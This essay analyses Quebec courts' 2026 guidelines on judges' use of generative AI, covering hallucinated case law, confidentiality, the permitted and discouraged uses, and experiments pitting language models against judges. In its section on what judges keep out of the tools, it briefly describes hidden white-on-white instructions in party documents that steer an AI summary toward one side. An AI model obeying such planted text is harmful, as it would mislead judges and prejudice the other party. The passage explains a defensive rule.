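# Quebec's common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI

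## Quebec's four courts and the spread of generative AI in their work

On 4 September 2026 the courts of Quebec announced common guidelines on how judges may use generative artificial intelligence, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Four chief judges had signed the text on 31 August: Geneviève Cotnam for the Court of Appeal, Marie-Anne Paquette for the Superior Court, Henri Richard for the Court of Québec and Nathalie Duchesne for the municipal courts. The courts' press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations that should help judges use the technology appropriately and show the public what judges may do with it.

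The chief judges also noted that no court in the province yet has an institutional tool, meaning an AI tool that the court has evaluated, authorized and deployed in its own secure environment. The courts' ten-page *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* reserve all decision-making for judges and allow AI only for a few supporting tasks, under strict conditions. Less than two weeks later, the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objected in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the courts had listed prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly.

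### Four courts, two governments

The Court of Appeal is the province's highest court and hears appeals from the Superior Court and the Court of Québec. The Superior Court is the court of general jurisdiction, so it hears every case that no statute gives to another court. In practice, these are large civil claims, divorces, commercial disputes and the most serious criminal trials. Its judges handle thousands of cases a year, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The Court of Québec hears smaller civil claims (including small claims, where people normally appear without a lawyer), most criminal prosecutions and cases about young people. Municipal courts hear cases about traffic and by-law offences, unpaid municipal taxes and, in some cities, less serious criminal charges.

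The federal government appoints the judges of the Court of Appeal and the Superior Court, and the Quebec government appoints those of the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. Which body a judge answers to depends on which government appointed them. Complaints against federally appointed judges go to the Canadian Judicial Council (the Council), a body of chief justices that also publishes ethical guidance for them. Complaints against judges appointed by Quebec go to a provincial body, the Conseil de la magistrature du Québec, which applies Quebec's own codes of judicial ethics.

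The joint guidelines do not put all four courts in the same position. The Canadian Judicial Council had already issued its own *AI Guidelines* (2024), so a Superior Court judge who wonders whether a use of AI is acceptable has both documents to consider. A Court of Québec judge can also read the Council's advice, but the Council has no disciplinary power over that judge.

### What the software does, and what judges have to protect

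Generative AI is software that produces text or other content from statistical patterns learned from training data. A chatbot's language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text. The courts' definition also covers some transcription and machine-translation tools, because these can run on the same kind of model, so a judge may use generative AI without ever opening a chatbot.

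A hallucination is false content that a generative AI tool presents as fact. The *Guide pratique pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, published by the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar association, gives the example of a tool citing a judgment or statute that does not exist. Legal citations are unusually easy to fake by accident because they have a rigid form (party names, a year, an abbreviation for the court, a number), and a model that has processed many of them can produce one that looks correct but refers to nothing. Most publicly available tools do not search a legal database when a user asks for case law, according to CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026). Anyone can use a free site such as CanLII, which publishes Canadian judgments, to check whether a decision exists, but checking whether it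 supports the point it is cited for takes longer because someone has to read it.

Judicial independence is one of two older legal ideas that explain why a judge's use of generative AI raises questions that a lawyer's use does not. It means that the judge decides free of influence from the government, the legislature, the parties or anyone else. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the lawyer Lee (2026) connects it to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal to anyone facing a criminal charge. She finds it strange to involve a system with opaque reasoning where that guarantee applies.

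Secrecy of deliberation is the rule that how a judge reached a decision, including notes and drafts, stays confidential. Text typed into a consumer chatbot goes to a company's servers, and the company may store it and train its next model on it, as the Barreau du Québec warns people who represent themselves. This is a privacy problem for litigants, and a judge who enters a draft judgment could be disclosing part of the deliberation to an outsider.

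### AI arrives with the litigants

The courts first encountered generative AI in documents filed by other people. In a notice published on 24 October 2023, less than eleven months after ChatGPT's release, the Superior Court asked lawyers and litigants to be cautious, to take their legal references from reliable sources (court websites, recognized commercial publishers, established public services) and to keep "meaningful human control" over anything a tool generated. The Court of Appeal, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts issued similar notices. None of the notices banned AI, as the lawyer Petit (2025) points out in *AI in the Courtroom*, but they left the person who files a document fully responsible for it.

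Quebec's courts addressed generative AI early. Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* counts at least nine Canadian courts that issued directives or cautions in 2023. That December, the Federal Court went further and required a signed declaration with any AI-generated filing. But *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found no policy at 167 of the 249 bodies.

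A notice or a declaration may not do much, though. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) argues that a person who does not know that chatbots invent cases will certify in good faith that the cases are real, and the judge still has to find the fakes.

*Specter Aviation v. Laprade* (2025 QCCS 3521) is apparently the first Quebec case in which a judge punished someone for unverified use of AI. A man representing himself was contesting a request that the Superior Court recognize a 2021 arbitration award made in Paris. He had relied on AI for support. The other side replied with a table of eight problems, including non-existent quotations and decisions that no court had made. At the hearing, the man did not deny that some of his references might be hallucinations.

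Justice Morin found his grounds unconvincing in any case. On 1 October 2025, Morin also ordered him to pay $5,000 under article 342 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a court punish a substantial breach in the conduct of a case, even without bad faith. Morin treated citing invented authorities as a serious breach, whether intentional or simply negligent. People who represent themselves get some latitude, but "fabrication or shams cannot be tolerated to facilitate access to justice." In the same judgment, Morin wrote that courts should welcome tools that widen access to justice, and control them.

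The $5,000 was a lot for an AI case at that date. The earlier Canadian orders that Petit lists range from $100 to $1,000 and mostly compensate for wasted time, while Morin wanted to deter. The amount was unremarkable for article 342, which a judge had once used to order $100,000 over late filings. The range of amounts has since widened. In *Inconsistent consequences*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $17,550 personally, and that in 60 of 177 decisions the adjudicator noticed the problem and imposed nothing.

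### Paquette's warning

In an interview published in August 2026 in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026), Chief Justice Paquette of the Superior Court described how generative AI affects the court's daily work. She said many filings by people without lawyers are now clearer, better organized and closer to the form that a court expects, which she called "not a trivial benefit". But she and her colleagues also see more fake citations and irrelevant authorities, often in documents that look polished but contain little substance.

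The files are also longer, because a litigant can now produce another thirty pages with almost no effort. Paquette sees this first-hand in applications from people whom a court has declared vexatious litigants (people who keep bringing meritless lawsuits). They need the chief justice's permission to start a new case, and over the past year their applications have become noticeably longer and more sophisticated.

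She worries most about verification. If judges and law clerks cannot trust the references in a filing, they may need to check every authority it cites. A fabricated quotation is also harder to catch than a weak argument because it looks legitimate. Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice told Mach that reading submissions "used to be one job" and is now two.

Paquette called her observations "necessarily impressionistic", since a court has no way to confirm that someone used AI to prepare a filing. Vexatious litigants are also a poor sample of the public. There is some evidence, however, that using AI for one's own case is common. The National Self-Represented Litigants Project, which supports people without lawyers, has asked about AI in its intake survey since April 2024. By June 2026, 51.4% of respondents had reported using it for their case. The figure may not hold for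 everyone, because respondents had gone looking for help online. It may also be too low, since some respondents seem not to have recognized the tools they used as AI.

### Counting the invented cases

The best available count comes from Courtready, a Toronto legal technology company. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that, as of 4 November 2026, Courtready's database held 284 Canadian decisions in which a court or tribunal had noted a problematic use of AI. In 230 of them, someone had cited decisions that do not exist. Quebec accounted for 37 of the 284. Eleven of the Quebec cases led to a severe sanction and 14 to a warning, and Courtready found no recorded sanction in the other 12.

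The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and it announced an earlier version of the count alongside CaseCheck, its own citation-checking tool. But its method is simple enough to judge. Courtready (2026) explained in its March release that its staff search CanLII by hand, using keywords to find the phrases judges write when they cannot find an authority, as well as decisions that openly discuss AI in legal proceedings. It updates the list weekly.

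A search like that cannot find a fake citation that nobody noticed, one that a judge noticed but did not mention, or a decision that CanLII never published. Macintosh Zheng calls the result a floor, which seems right for the total number of invented citations. It is less clearly a floor for the number that AI invented, because in 29 of the 111 decisions that Courtready had found by March, the court never established where the fictitious cases came from.

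Vernier gives 8 decisions for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to 24 September. Misuse has very probably grown, but judges have also learned to look for it, which raises the number of decisions that mention it. The totals of 111 in March and 284 in November are not directly comparable, because the March figure covered only decisions about non-existent cases. The matching November figure is 230, more than double the figure eight months earlier.

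Courtready counts administrative tribunals as well as courts, so some of Quebec's 37 may not come from the four courts that signed the guidelines. The number is also somewhat low for a province with more than a fifth of Canada's population. Quebec litigants may misuse AI less, or the keyword searches may catch less in French.

### From litigants to judges

The invented authorities in *Specter Aviation* came from a litigant, and Paquette's warning was also about litigants. But some judges were using the same tools, and Petit found traces of this use in published decisions. At least twice, a small claims judge attached an English translation by ChatGPT as a courtesy, noting that it had no legal value and that the French text prevailed. A Superior Court decision in a family case included a link to Statistics Canada with a tag in the address showing that it came from ChatGPT, although the reasoning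 rested on primary sources and case law.

These uses look harmless, and the first was done openly, but they were probably not the only ones. By 2024, several judges of the Superior Court of Québec were using AI tools on their own, without institutional oversight. The Canadian Judicial Council suspected that year that other judges in the country might be using generative AI without realizing it.

Paquette told Mach that a ruling based on fabricated material would have a dramatic effect on the public's trust in the justice system. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), *La Presse* had already reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, which raised the unproven possibility that the judge had used generative AI to prepare it.

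## What the guidelines tell judges

The *La Presse* story gave Quebec's judges a sense of urgency and set them to work on the guidelines, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les juges en chef émettent des directives strictes aux juges* (2026). Canadian Lawyer surveyed the country's courts in April 2026 and found that Quebec's Court of Appeal and Superior Court already had some of the most developed AI policies in Canada.

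The document has a preamble, seven numbered sections and Annex A, a questionnaire for judges thinking of using a tool. The original is in French. *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from Quebec's courts, gives the English title as *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Judges*.

In the preamble, Quebec's courts give their main reasons for caution: judging is a human activity, the software is opaque, and no institutional tool is available. They call the guidelines recommendations and say they are not encouraging judges to adopt the technology. Their one rule without exceptions is that judges may not delegate any part of the decision-making function to a generative AI system, however sophisticated.

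### Scope and definition

The guidelines apply to the judges of the four courts. The courts do not mention law clerks or other staff, although a clerk may well look up authorities or prepare a summary. A judge who relied on a clerk's AI-generated summary would presumably be responsible for it, since the judge is responsible for everything in the decision.

Section 1 gives the courts' three aims: to preserve the basic values of justice (independence, impartiality, fairness, equality, human rights and access to justice), to restate that judges are accountable, and to maintain public trust. The press release adds the confidentiality, security and protection of data, which *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges' use of generative AI* (Carolino, 2026) also lists as an aim.

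The courts also say they are regulating the use of AI tools, not judges' working methods. Judges can still write notes by hand, type them or dictate them, but the same need for caution applies to any notes put into an AI tool. The care required depends on how sensitive the content is and what guarantees come with the tool.

Section 2 defines generative AI to include some transcription and machine-translation tools as well as large language models. A judge who dictates into a phone app or pastes a paragraph into an online translator may therefore be using generative AI, depending on the underlying model, which the user usually cannot see. The courts name no products, but they say that a companion document may list the tools they use or are evaluating, and that such a list would change over time.

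The courts then state that generative AI does not understand law, exercise judgment or take responsibility, and cannot by itself explain its reasoning in the legal sense. They see potential in specialized tools built and authorized for court work, provided that someone evaluates them rigorously first. But they add that "in any event" generative AI can only be a secondary aid, never a source of authority, legal reasoning, assessment of evidence or decision. This limit would apply even to an institutional tool, though such a tool would solve some of the problems with data.

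### The judge answers for every error

Under section 3, the judge remains fully responsible for the legal reasoning, the content of the decision, the accuracy of the facts and of every reference, quotation and authority, and the consequences of any use of generative AI. The English translation published by CFJC Today reads, "No error can be attributed to the tool used." Using a tool also does not reduce the judge's duty to verify.

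So a judge whose decision cites a hallucinated case cannot blame the software. Justice Morin held the litigant in *Specter Aviation* to much the same standard but could also punish him, whereas section 3 carries no penalty. Rules outside the guidelines determine what happens to the judge or the judgment.

The courts also do not ask judges to disclose their use of AI to the parties. Judges must be able to explain the result, but section 3 and the later conditions do not require them to volunteer an explanation.

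### Uses that the courts advise against

Section 4 starts from a general principle: judges should not use generative AI for any activity that directly touches their power to decide. The courts then list six uses that they do not recommend:

- substantive legal reasoning;
- analysing the facts and characterizing them in law;
- assessing evidence and credibility;
- determining the outcome of a case;
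- writing all or part of the reasons that analyse, justify or decide, including the legal analysis, the assessment of credibility, the weighing of relevant factors and anything that determines or steers the outcome;
- looking for outside information or analysis that could influence the decision, if the parties have had no chance to debate it.

The courts present these as examples, introducing them with *notamment* ("in particular"). The first five follow fairly directly from the principle. The sixth, which is missing from the summary in CFJC Today, protects a separate rule, that judges decide on material both sides have had a chance to answer. A judge who asks a chatbot how long an injury takes to heal has in effect taken evidence that neither side could challenge. The family decision whose Statistics Canada link contains a ChatGPT tag could raise the same problem if the parties had not discussed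 the figures.

Section 4.3 adds what the courts call a clear line of demarcation. A judge must not use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility or interpret disputed facts, interpret the relevance of facts, or formulate the reasons for a decision.

Because of the word "effect", a use can fail this test whatever the judge intended. For example, a judge may want only a neutral account of what a witness said, but the use fails if the account in practice settles which parts of the testimony matter. The test is also hard to apply in advance, because the judge can see an output's effect only after reading it.

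The test and the list do not match exactly. The list covers the analysis of any facts, while the test covers the interpretation of disputed facts and the relevance of all facts. The list also includes looking for outside information, which the test does not mention. This use therefore remains "not recommended" unless the information determines the outcome or has one of the other three effects.

### Five uses that judges may consider

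Section 5 is about what remains. A judge may consider generative AI, with caution, for tasks that are incidental to judicial work, as long as the use harms no basic value of justice and breaches no ethical duty. The courts give five examples:

- correcting, revising, rephrasing or translating texts that the judge has already written, purely as a matter of language, and not including draft judgments;
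- some incidental administrative tasks with no link to judicial reasoning;
- preparing a chronology from facts that the judge has already identified;
- producing a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of events, without any assessment, interpretation, normative selection or conclusion;
- locating information in a closed source, meaning a specific document that the judge gives to the tool (as opposed to an open search of the web), and always checking the result against that source.

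The first item excludes draft judgments, so the courts advise against pasting one into a chatbot even to fix the grammar. CFJC Today reports that judges may use AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but it omits this exclusion, so its readers could reasonably think that draft judgments are covered. Judgments are the main thing judges write, so the permission mostly covers other texts, such as speeches, letters and training material.

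For a chronology, the judge chooses the facts and the tool puts them in order. For a summary, the tool also has to select material, because any summary shorter than its source leaves something out. The courts therefore distinguish two kinds of selection. A tool may help with descriptive selection, which means restating who said or wrote what, and in what order, in a way that a reader can check against the source. Only the judge may do normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

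Suppose a witness says she left the house at nine, then says under cross-examination that she is no longer sure of the time. A tool could report both statements in order, but it could not report that the second weakens her evidence, and a judge could not ask it whether it does. The courts' definition does not resolve the harder question of whether a tool can produce a useful summary without deciding what matters.

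Searching for case law is on neither list, which is surprising because invented case law prompted the guidelines. It is hard to fit under the fifth permitted use, which covers only documents the judge has supplied. It is not clearly outside information under section 4 either, since judges routinely look up law that the parties have not cited. On a cautious reading, judges should not ask a chatbot for precedents. The questionnaire in Annex A supports this reading, but the courts never state it explicitly.

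#### AI text in a judgment

After the list of five uses, the guidelines also allow a judge to use strictly descriptive generated content as a working basis, or for the descriptive or background part of a text. The judge must verify all of it, rework it, change it where necessary and take full responsibility for it.

The courts do not say whether "a text" includes a judgment, but it very probably does. In section 4 they advise against using AI to write the reasons that analyse, justify or decide, but this advice does not cover the neutral account of the facts and procedure that opens most judgments. A paragraph that started as an AI summary of the pleadings could therefore end up in a published decision. Canadian Lawyer slightly overstates the guidelines when it lists "drafting any part of their reasons" among the uses they rule out.

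Judges may copy descriptive passages from the tool into a draft judgment, but should not give the draft to the tool. A judge who wants to edit a summary to fit the rest of the judgment has to do so without AI.

### The five conditions

Every permitted use also has to meet five conditions, which the courts call imperative:

- full and continuous human control;
- independent verification of all generated content;
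- no confidential or identifiable data;
- an understanding of the tool's limits;
- the ability to explain the final result and take full responsibility for it.

The courts require judges to verify an AI tool's output by going back to their own notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision, depending on the case. Asking the same tool whether its answer is correct would not count, nor would asking a second AI tool, since the judge would still not have looked at the source. Verifying a summary of a day's testimony could mean reading or listening to much of it again.

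The ban on identifiable data covers more than confidential information. Most court files are open to the public, so the parties' names are often not secret, but they still identify people. Read literally, the ban requires a judge to remove names and other identifying details even from a public document before using AI to summarize it. It also makes it hard to justify the courtesy translations that some small claims judges made with ChatGPT, because a finished judgment still names the parties, even if it may no longer be a draft.

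Section 5 ends with a recommendation to abstain when in doubt.

### What judges should keep out of the tools

Section 6 begins by stating that the duties of confidentiality and secrecy of deliberation apply in full to any use of generative AI. Judges should therefore not share with a tool any draft judgments, notes about an ongoing case, or information that a statute or court order protects. That last category would include the identity of a complainant under a publication ban.

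Since no court supplies an institutional tool, judges also have to check that the settings of whatever product they use prevent the provider from using the data entered to train or improve the system. If a judge is unsure how the settings work, the courts again recommend abstaining. This check addresses only one way data can leak, since a provider that does not train on a judge's text may still store it. The general condition against entering confidential data applies even when the settings are right.

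The courts recommend that judges submit no recordings to generative AI until a tool for transcribing or processing them has gone through an institutional evaluation, which none has yet. This limits how judges can produce the descriptive summary of testimony that section 5 allows. Since they should not upload the audio or notes on an ongoing case, the summary would apparently have to start from a written transcript without names.

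Documents from the parties or third parties can also contain hidden instructions, which are text that a human reader does not see but that changes how an AI tool responds. For example, someone could put white text on a white page instructing the tool to present one side's argument favourably, and a judge who uploaded the file might get a slanted summary with no sign that anything was wrong. The courts therefore say that judges must not give such documents to a tool without first appropriately checking their content, origin and format.

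As Canadian Lawyer points out, section 6 of the guidelines does not explain what an appropriate check is. The closest thing to a standard is in Annex A, where judges ask themselves whether they have shown reasonable vigilance about a document's origin, format and plausibility. This gives some idea of the effort expected but no method, and a judge who carefully read every visible word of a document could still miss hidden white text.

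### Competence, training and review

Section 7 says that judges need adequate technological competence to use generative AI responsibly, but not specialized technical expertise. They should understand the tools' general capabilities and structural limits. They should also be able to distinguish technical, descriptive, organizational or linguistic help from judicial reasoning, view everything a tool generates critically, and recognize the risks of documents from third parties.

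The courts also expect judges to recognize hallucinations, bias, factual errors and cognitive anchoring. Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees, in this case the tool's, tends to influence their later judgment. It can do harm even when everything in the output is true. A judge who first reads an accurate but one-sided summary may then read the file looking for what the summary emphasized.

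Under the last item on the list, judges should understand that apparent gains in efficiency never excuse them from full verification, and that the checking may cancel the gains. This warning follows from the conditions in section 5. If a judge has to compare every line of a summary with the source, the summary saves time mainly where checking a text is much quicker than writing it.

The courts undertake to ensure that judges get periodic training, current information about risks and good practice, and institutional support that keeps up with the tools. These measures are meant to make judges more careful and more independent in their use of AI "without promoting its adoption". The courts do not specify the hours of training or a start date. Canadian Lawyer notes that the training accompanies the guidelines and is not a precondition for using a tool, so judges without training may still use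 AI for the permitted tasks if they understand the tool's limits.

The courts plan to review the guidelines periodically in light of new technology, their own experience, the possible arrival of secure institutional systems, and the best judicial practices in Canada and comparable jurisdictions. They give no date for the first review.

### The questionnaire in Annex A

Annex A, which takes up the last three pages, is an eight-step questionnaire that judges can use to assess a planned use of AI. The courts describe it as optional, separate from the guidelines and without normative force. Judges may adapt it, and it is neither a test nor a condition of compliance.

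| Step | What the judge considers | Answer needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nature of the task | Does it directly or indirectly concern legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence or credibility, the outcome, or the analytical reasons? | No |
| 2. Role of AI | Is AI only a secondary aid, and not a source of authority, reasoning or decision? | Yes |
| 3. Content requested | Is the use limited to language correction or translation, a chronology of facts already identified, a strictly descriptive summary, or a search in closed sources? | Yes |
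| 4. No interpretation | Do the instructions to the tool ask it to interpret facts, select what is relevant, draw conclusions, assess credibility or consistency, or steer the reasoning? | No |
| 5. Data | Do the data include draft judgments, notes on an ongoing case or legally protected information? | No |
| | Has the judge checked the content, origin and format of any documents from parties or third parties? | Yes |
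| 6. Verification | Can the judge verify everything, check decisive information at the source, explain how he or she used the result, take responsibility for it, and reject any suggestion without having to justify doing so? | Yes |
| 7. Anchoring | Did the judge form an analysis before consulting the tool, avoid using its output as a starting point for the reasons (descriptive material excepted), and keep a record of that earlier thinking? | Yes |
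| 8. Public trust | Would the use survive an explanation to a colleague, an institutional review and hypothetical disclosure to the public? | Yes |

If a judge gets through all eight steps, the use only "can be considered, under strict conditions". A wrong answer at any step leads to a recommendation against the use, and so does uncertainty, except at the sixth step, where the only choices are yes and no.

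Some steps in the annex are stricter than the sections they refer to. Section 4 concerns activities directly linked to the power to decide, while step 1 also includes indirect links. Step 3 leaves out administrative tasks, which section 5 allows, so a judge who wanted help with the agenda for a staff meeting would have to answer no and would be advised against it. The omission is probably an oversight, and since the annex has no normative force, section 5 should prevail.

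According to step 5, very little data connected with a judge's deliberation falls outside the protected categories in practice, and a judge who is in doubt should treat the data as protected. If that is right, most of the material a judge works with fails at step 5, however harmless the task.

The document's only concrete protection against anchoring is in step 7 of the annex, which judges are free to ignore. There the courts suggest that judges think first, write down their thinking and then open the tool. In section 7 the courts only ask judges to recognize the risk. The heading of step 7 refers to section 5.3, but the five conditions there include no similar advice.

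### Recommendations, with some prohibitions among them

The courts call the guidelines recommendations in both the preamble and the press release, and much of the wording is advisory. Section 4 covers uses that are "not recommended", and the usual verb is *ne devraient pas* ("should not"). Section 5 describes tasks for which generative AI "could be considered".

Other parts of the guidelines use stronger language. Under section 4.3, AI that exceeds the limit *ne doit pas être utilisée* ("must not be used"), the conditions in section 5.3 are "imperative", and a judge "must" check the training settings. In the press release, Quebec's courts call the text recommendations, but the chief judges also speak of a strong gesture (*un geste fort*) and of rigorously controlling AI use by all judges. The courts' English announcement refers to "guidelines governing the use" of the technology and does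 not use the word "recommendations".

News reports mostly used the stricter tone. L'Écho de Laval calls the text strict directives in its headline. CFJC Today reports that judges "cannot" use AI for legal reasoning or for assessing evidence, although the French list only advises against these uses. The difference is small for those two uses because section 4.3 forbids much of the same conduct. It matters more for uses such as uploading a recording, which the courts advise against but do not forbid.

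The mixture makes partial sense if the strong verbs restate duties that judges already have, such as deciding personally and protecting confidential information, and the softer verbs advise judges on how to avoid even coming close to a breach. This reading fits section 4.3 and the training settings, but not all of section 6. There the courts write that judges "should not" give a tool their draft judgments, which secrecy of deliberation already protects, and that they "must not" give it a party's document without checking it first. Taken literally, the verbs would make uploading an unchecked expert report more serious than uploading a draft judgment, which the courts can hardly have meant.

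## The courts' reasons for strict limits

Quebec's courts explain their caution in the preamble. They write, in the English version that Lee quotes, that generative AI "possesses neither judgment nor conscience" and is not accountable in any way. They add that it cannot understand the human, social and legal context of a case, and conclude that it can never replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation.

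That passage combines two arguments. The first is that the software would judge badly because it does not understand law or people. The second is that even software that judged well would have no right to judge, because nobody appointed it and nobody can hold it to account. Better software could overcome only the first objection. The courts write that, however sophisticated AI is, it lacks judgment and no judge may delegate decisions to it. The claim about judgment is a prediction about technology, while the ban on delegation is a rule.

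Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court used both arguments when he annulled an arbitration award in April 2026. According to The Tribune, he held that an arbitrator could not delegate his decision to a third party, let alone to a language model. BLG (2026) reports that he listed the inability to exercise discretion among AI's risks.

The courts also consider the software's opacity enough, on its own, to justify their cautious approach.

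### Whether AI can do what judges do

The courts see judging as more than a technical exercise. It takes deliberation, attention to context, respect for dignity, a concern for fairness and a sense of moral responsibility, and they say no algorithm can fully reproduce it. AI systems only simulate some forms of human reasoning. *The Use of AI in Canadian Courts*, a paper prompted by the Federal Court's AI principles, argues that judges often weigh human, emotional information and consider a ruling's effect on public policy. "Mechanistic" software, it says, does not make that kind of decision. A judge deciding where a child will live, for example, may need to work out whether a parent's promise to stop drinking is sincere.

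Karen Eltis, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *Déléguer l'autorité au système ?* (2024) that software designed to conform to past decisions would stop the law from developing. Her example is *Edwards*, the 1929 case in which the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, recognized that women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate. An algorithm that followed precedent would have produced the opposite ruling. Eltis accepts that this matters less in areas such as contract law, where predictability may be worth more than flexibility.

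The example is less one-sided than it looks, because human judges also kept to the old law at first. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the women in 1928, and its decision was later reversed on appeal. But the appeal judges had to be willing to depart from the old law, and it is possible to test whether language models ever would.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and the independent researcher Shivam Saran have twice repeated experiments on US federal judges, using a language model in place of the judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal against a war crimes conviction, closely modelled on the real case of a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes.

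In the original experiment, which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed, some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant's character also varied, though it should have made no legal difference. He was either a remorseful man who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

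The 31 judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unrepentant, while the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions and found the opposite. The model followed precedent, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges did so about 40% of the time.

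The experimenters then tried to make GPT-4o less strict by telling it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider more than the formal rules. It still upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule. This gives Eltis some support, since even a direct instruction did not change the result.

Law students took part in an earlier version of the experiment, and their decisions were much closer to GPT-4o's than to the judges'. Posner and Saran treat this as a sign that the model is the worse judge, because otherwise students would be better judges than professionals. But the judges differed in this experiment by being swayed by a legally irrelevant fact, which is hard to see as a benefit of experience.

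The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. A woman had suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving, and a court had set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. The judges only had to choose which state's law applied. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law then capped it at $250,000.

In some versions the case was in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

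In 52% of their decisions, the 61 judges chose the answer that the designers considered correct. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. Less capable models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, because it applied the law of the shared home state even in Wyoming, where the rule forbade it.

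The 52% figure understates how well the judges did. In the Wyoming versions, 10 of 13 judges followed the rule. Most of the departures came from South Dakota, where only 22 of 48 chose the expected answer, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows only one answer. Some of these judges may have been using discretion that the law gave them. But 14 of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota made the mistake of looking at where the two people lived at the time of the trial. The legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident.

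The judges also seemed to avoid the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. The sample is too small to be sure why, but one plausible reason is that they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. If so, they were exercising something close to the human judgment valued in the preamble, and GPT-5 was not. Whether that makes GPT-5 a better or worse judge depends on how far a judge should bend the law to avoid an unfair result, which lawyers have long debated.

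Both experiments measured how well a model applies the law to settled facts when given all the relevant documents. Nobody testified, so there was no credibility to assess. The judges had an hour or less and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The 200 runs show how consistent one model is, not how 200 different decision-makers would rule. Consistency still matters because an earlier study that Posner and Saran cite found that models changed their answers when asked the same legal question again, and some did so on up to half of the questions.

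Whether a language model understands law remains unsettled, but a court can decide what to allow without answering that question, because the practical risk is that the tool will be wrong. At least for the best models, that risk is now a poor reason for strict limits when the facts are settled and the legal question is narrow. It remains a reasonable concern when a judge has to decide whom to believe, which is a large part of a trial judge's work and which neither experiment tested.

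### Who has the authority to decide

Even if a future tool passed every such test, the argument from legitimacy would remain. The government appoints judges under rules that protect them from later pressure. Judges hear the parties and sign their reasons. Their decisions can be appealed, and they can be disciplined for misconduct. A Quebec labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, limits the authority to decide a case to the administrative judge who examined it, according to its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities*. A correct answer from anyone else would not be the decision to which the parties are legally entitled.

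Lee defends the guidelines from the perspective of people accused of crimes. Canada has no single law on AI, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026), so existing law has to cover its use in court. Lee relies on section 11(d) of the Charter, which guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal. She thinks the guidelines protect the rule of law because an accused person can find out what a judge may do with AI and can cite a published standard if a judgment relies on an invented case. She wants British Columbia's courts to adopt a published standard too.

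She also draws on *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume a judge did the job properly unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently.

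Lee believes that a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems right for a judge who asks a chatbot which side should win. It is less clear for a judge who reaches a decision alone and then has software draft the explanation, because the test is about who did the thinking, and a judge can think through a text that someone else wrote. The judge in *Cojocaru* had copied from one side's lawyers, and the copying alone was not enough to invalidate the judgment.

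Accountability also depends on people being able to find out whether a judge used AI, and the guidelines do not require disclosure. This is a real weakness in the courts' position, which relies heavily on judges being answerable. Lee points out that without disclosure, a losing party can usually detect AI only through a citation that does not check out. Lawyers therefore have to check the judge's citations, when the court could simply have told them that the judge used AI.

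### Eltis on the companies behind the tools

Eltis is concerned that when judges rely on AI, the private companies that build it gain power. These companies are often foreign, and they are not subject to any appointment process or public accountability. She argues that the parties and the public have a right to know who decided a case and by what authority. If a judge relies on a company's product, people may reasonably conclude that the company has in effect been appointed to the bench without authorization, or that the judge has given up the job. She adds that these companies generally aim to collect and sell data, which is hard to reconcile with a court's duty to protect litigants.

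Her other concern is what she calls *dé-agencement*, a loss of judges' confidence in their own ability to decide. AI output that sounds confident even when it is hallucinated could make a judge doubt a sound conclusion. Her main evidence is a study by Rachel Stern and colleagues of automation in Chinese courts. She offers no data on Canadian judges, so this is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured in Quebec.

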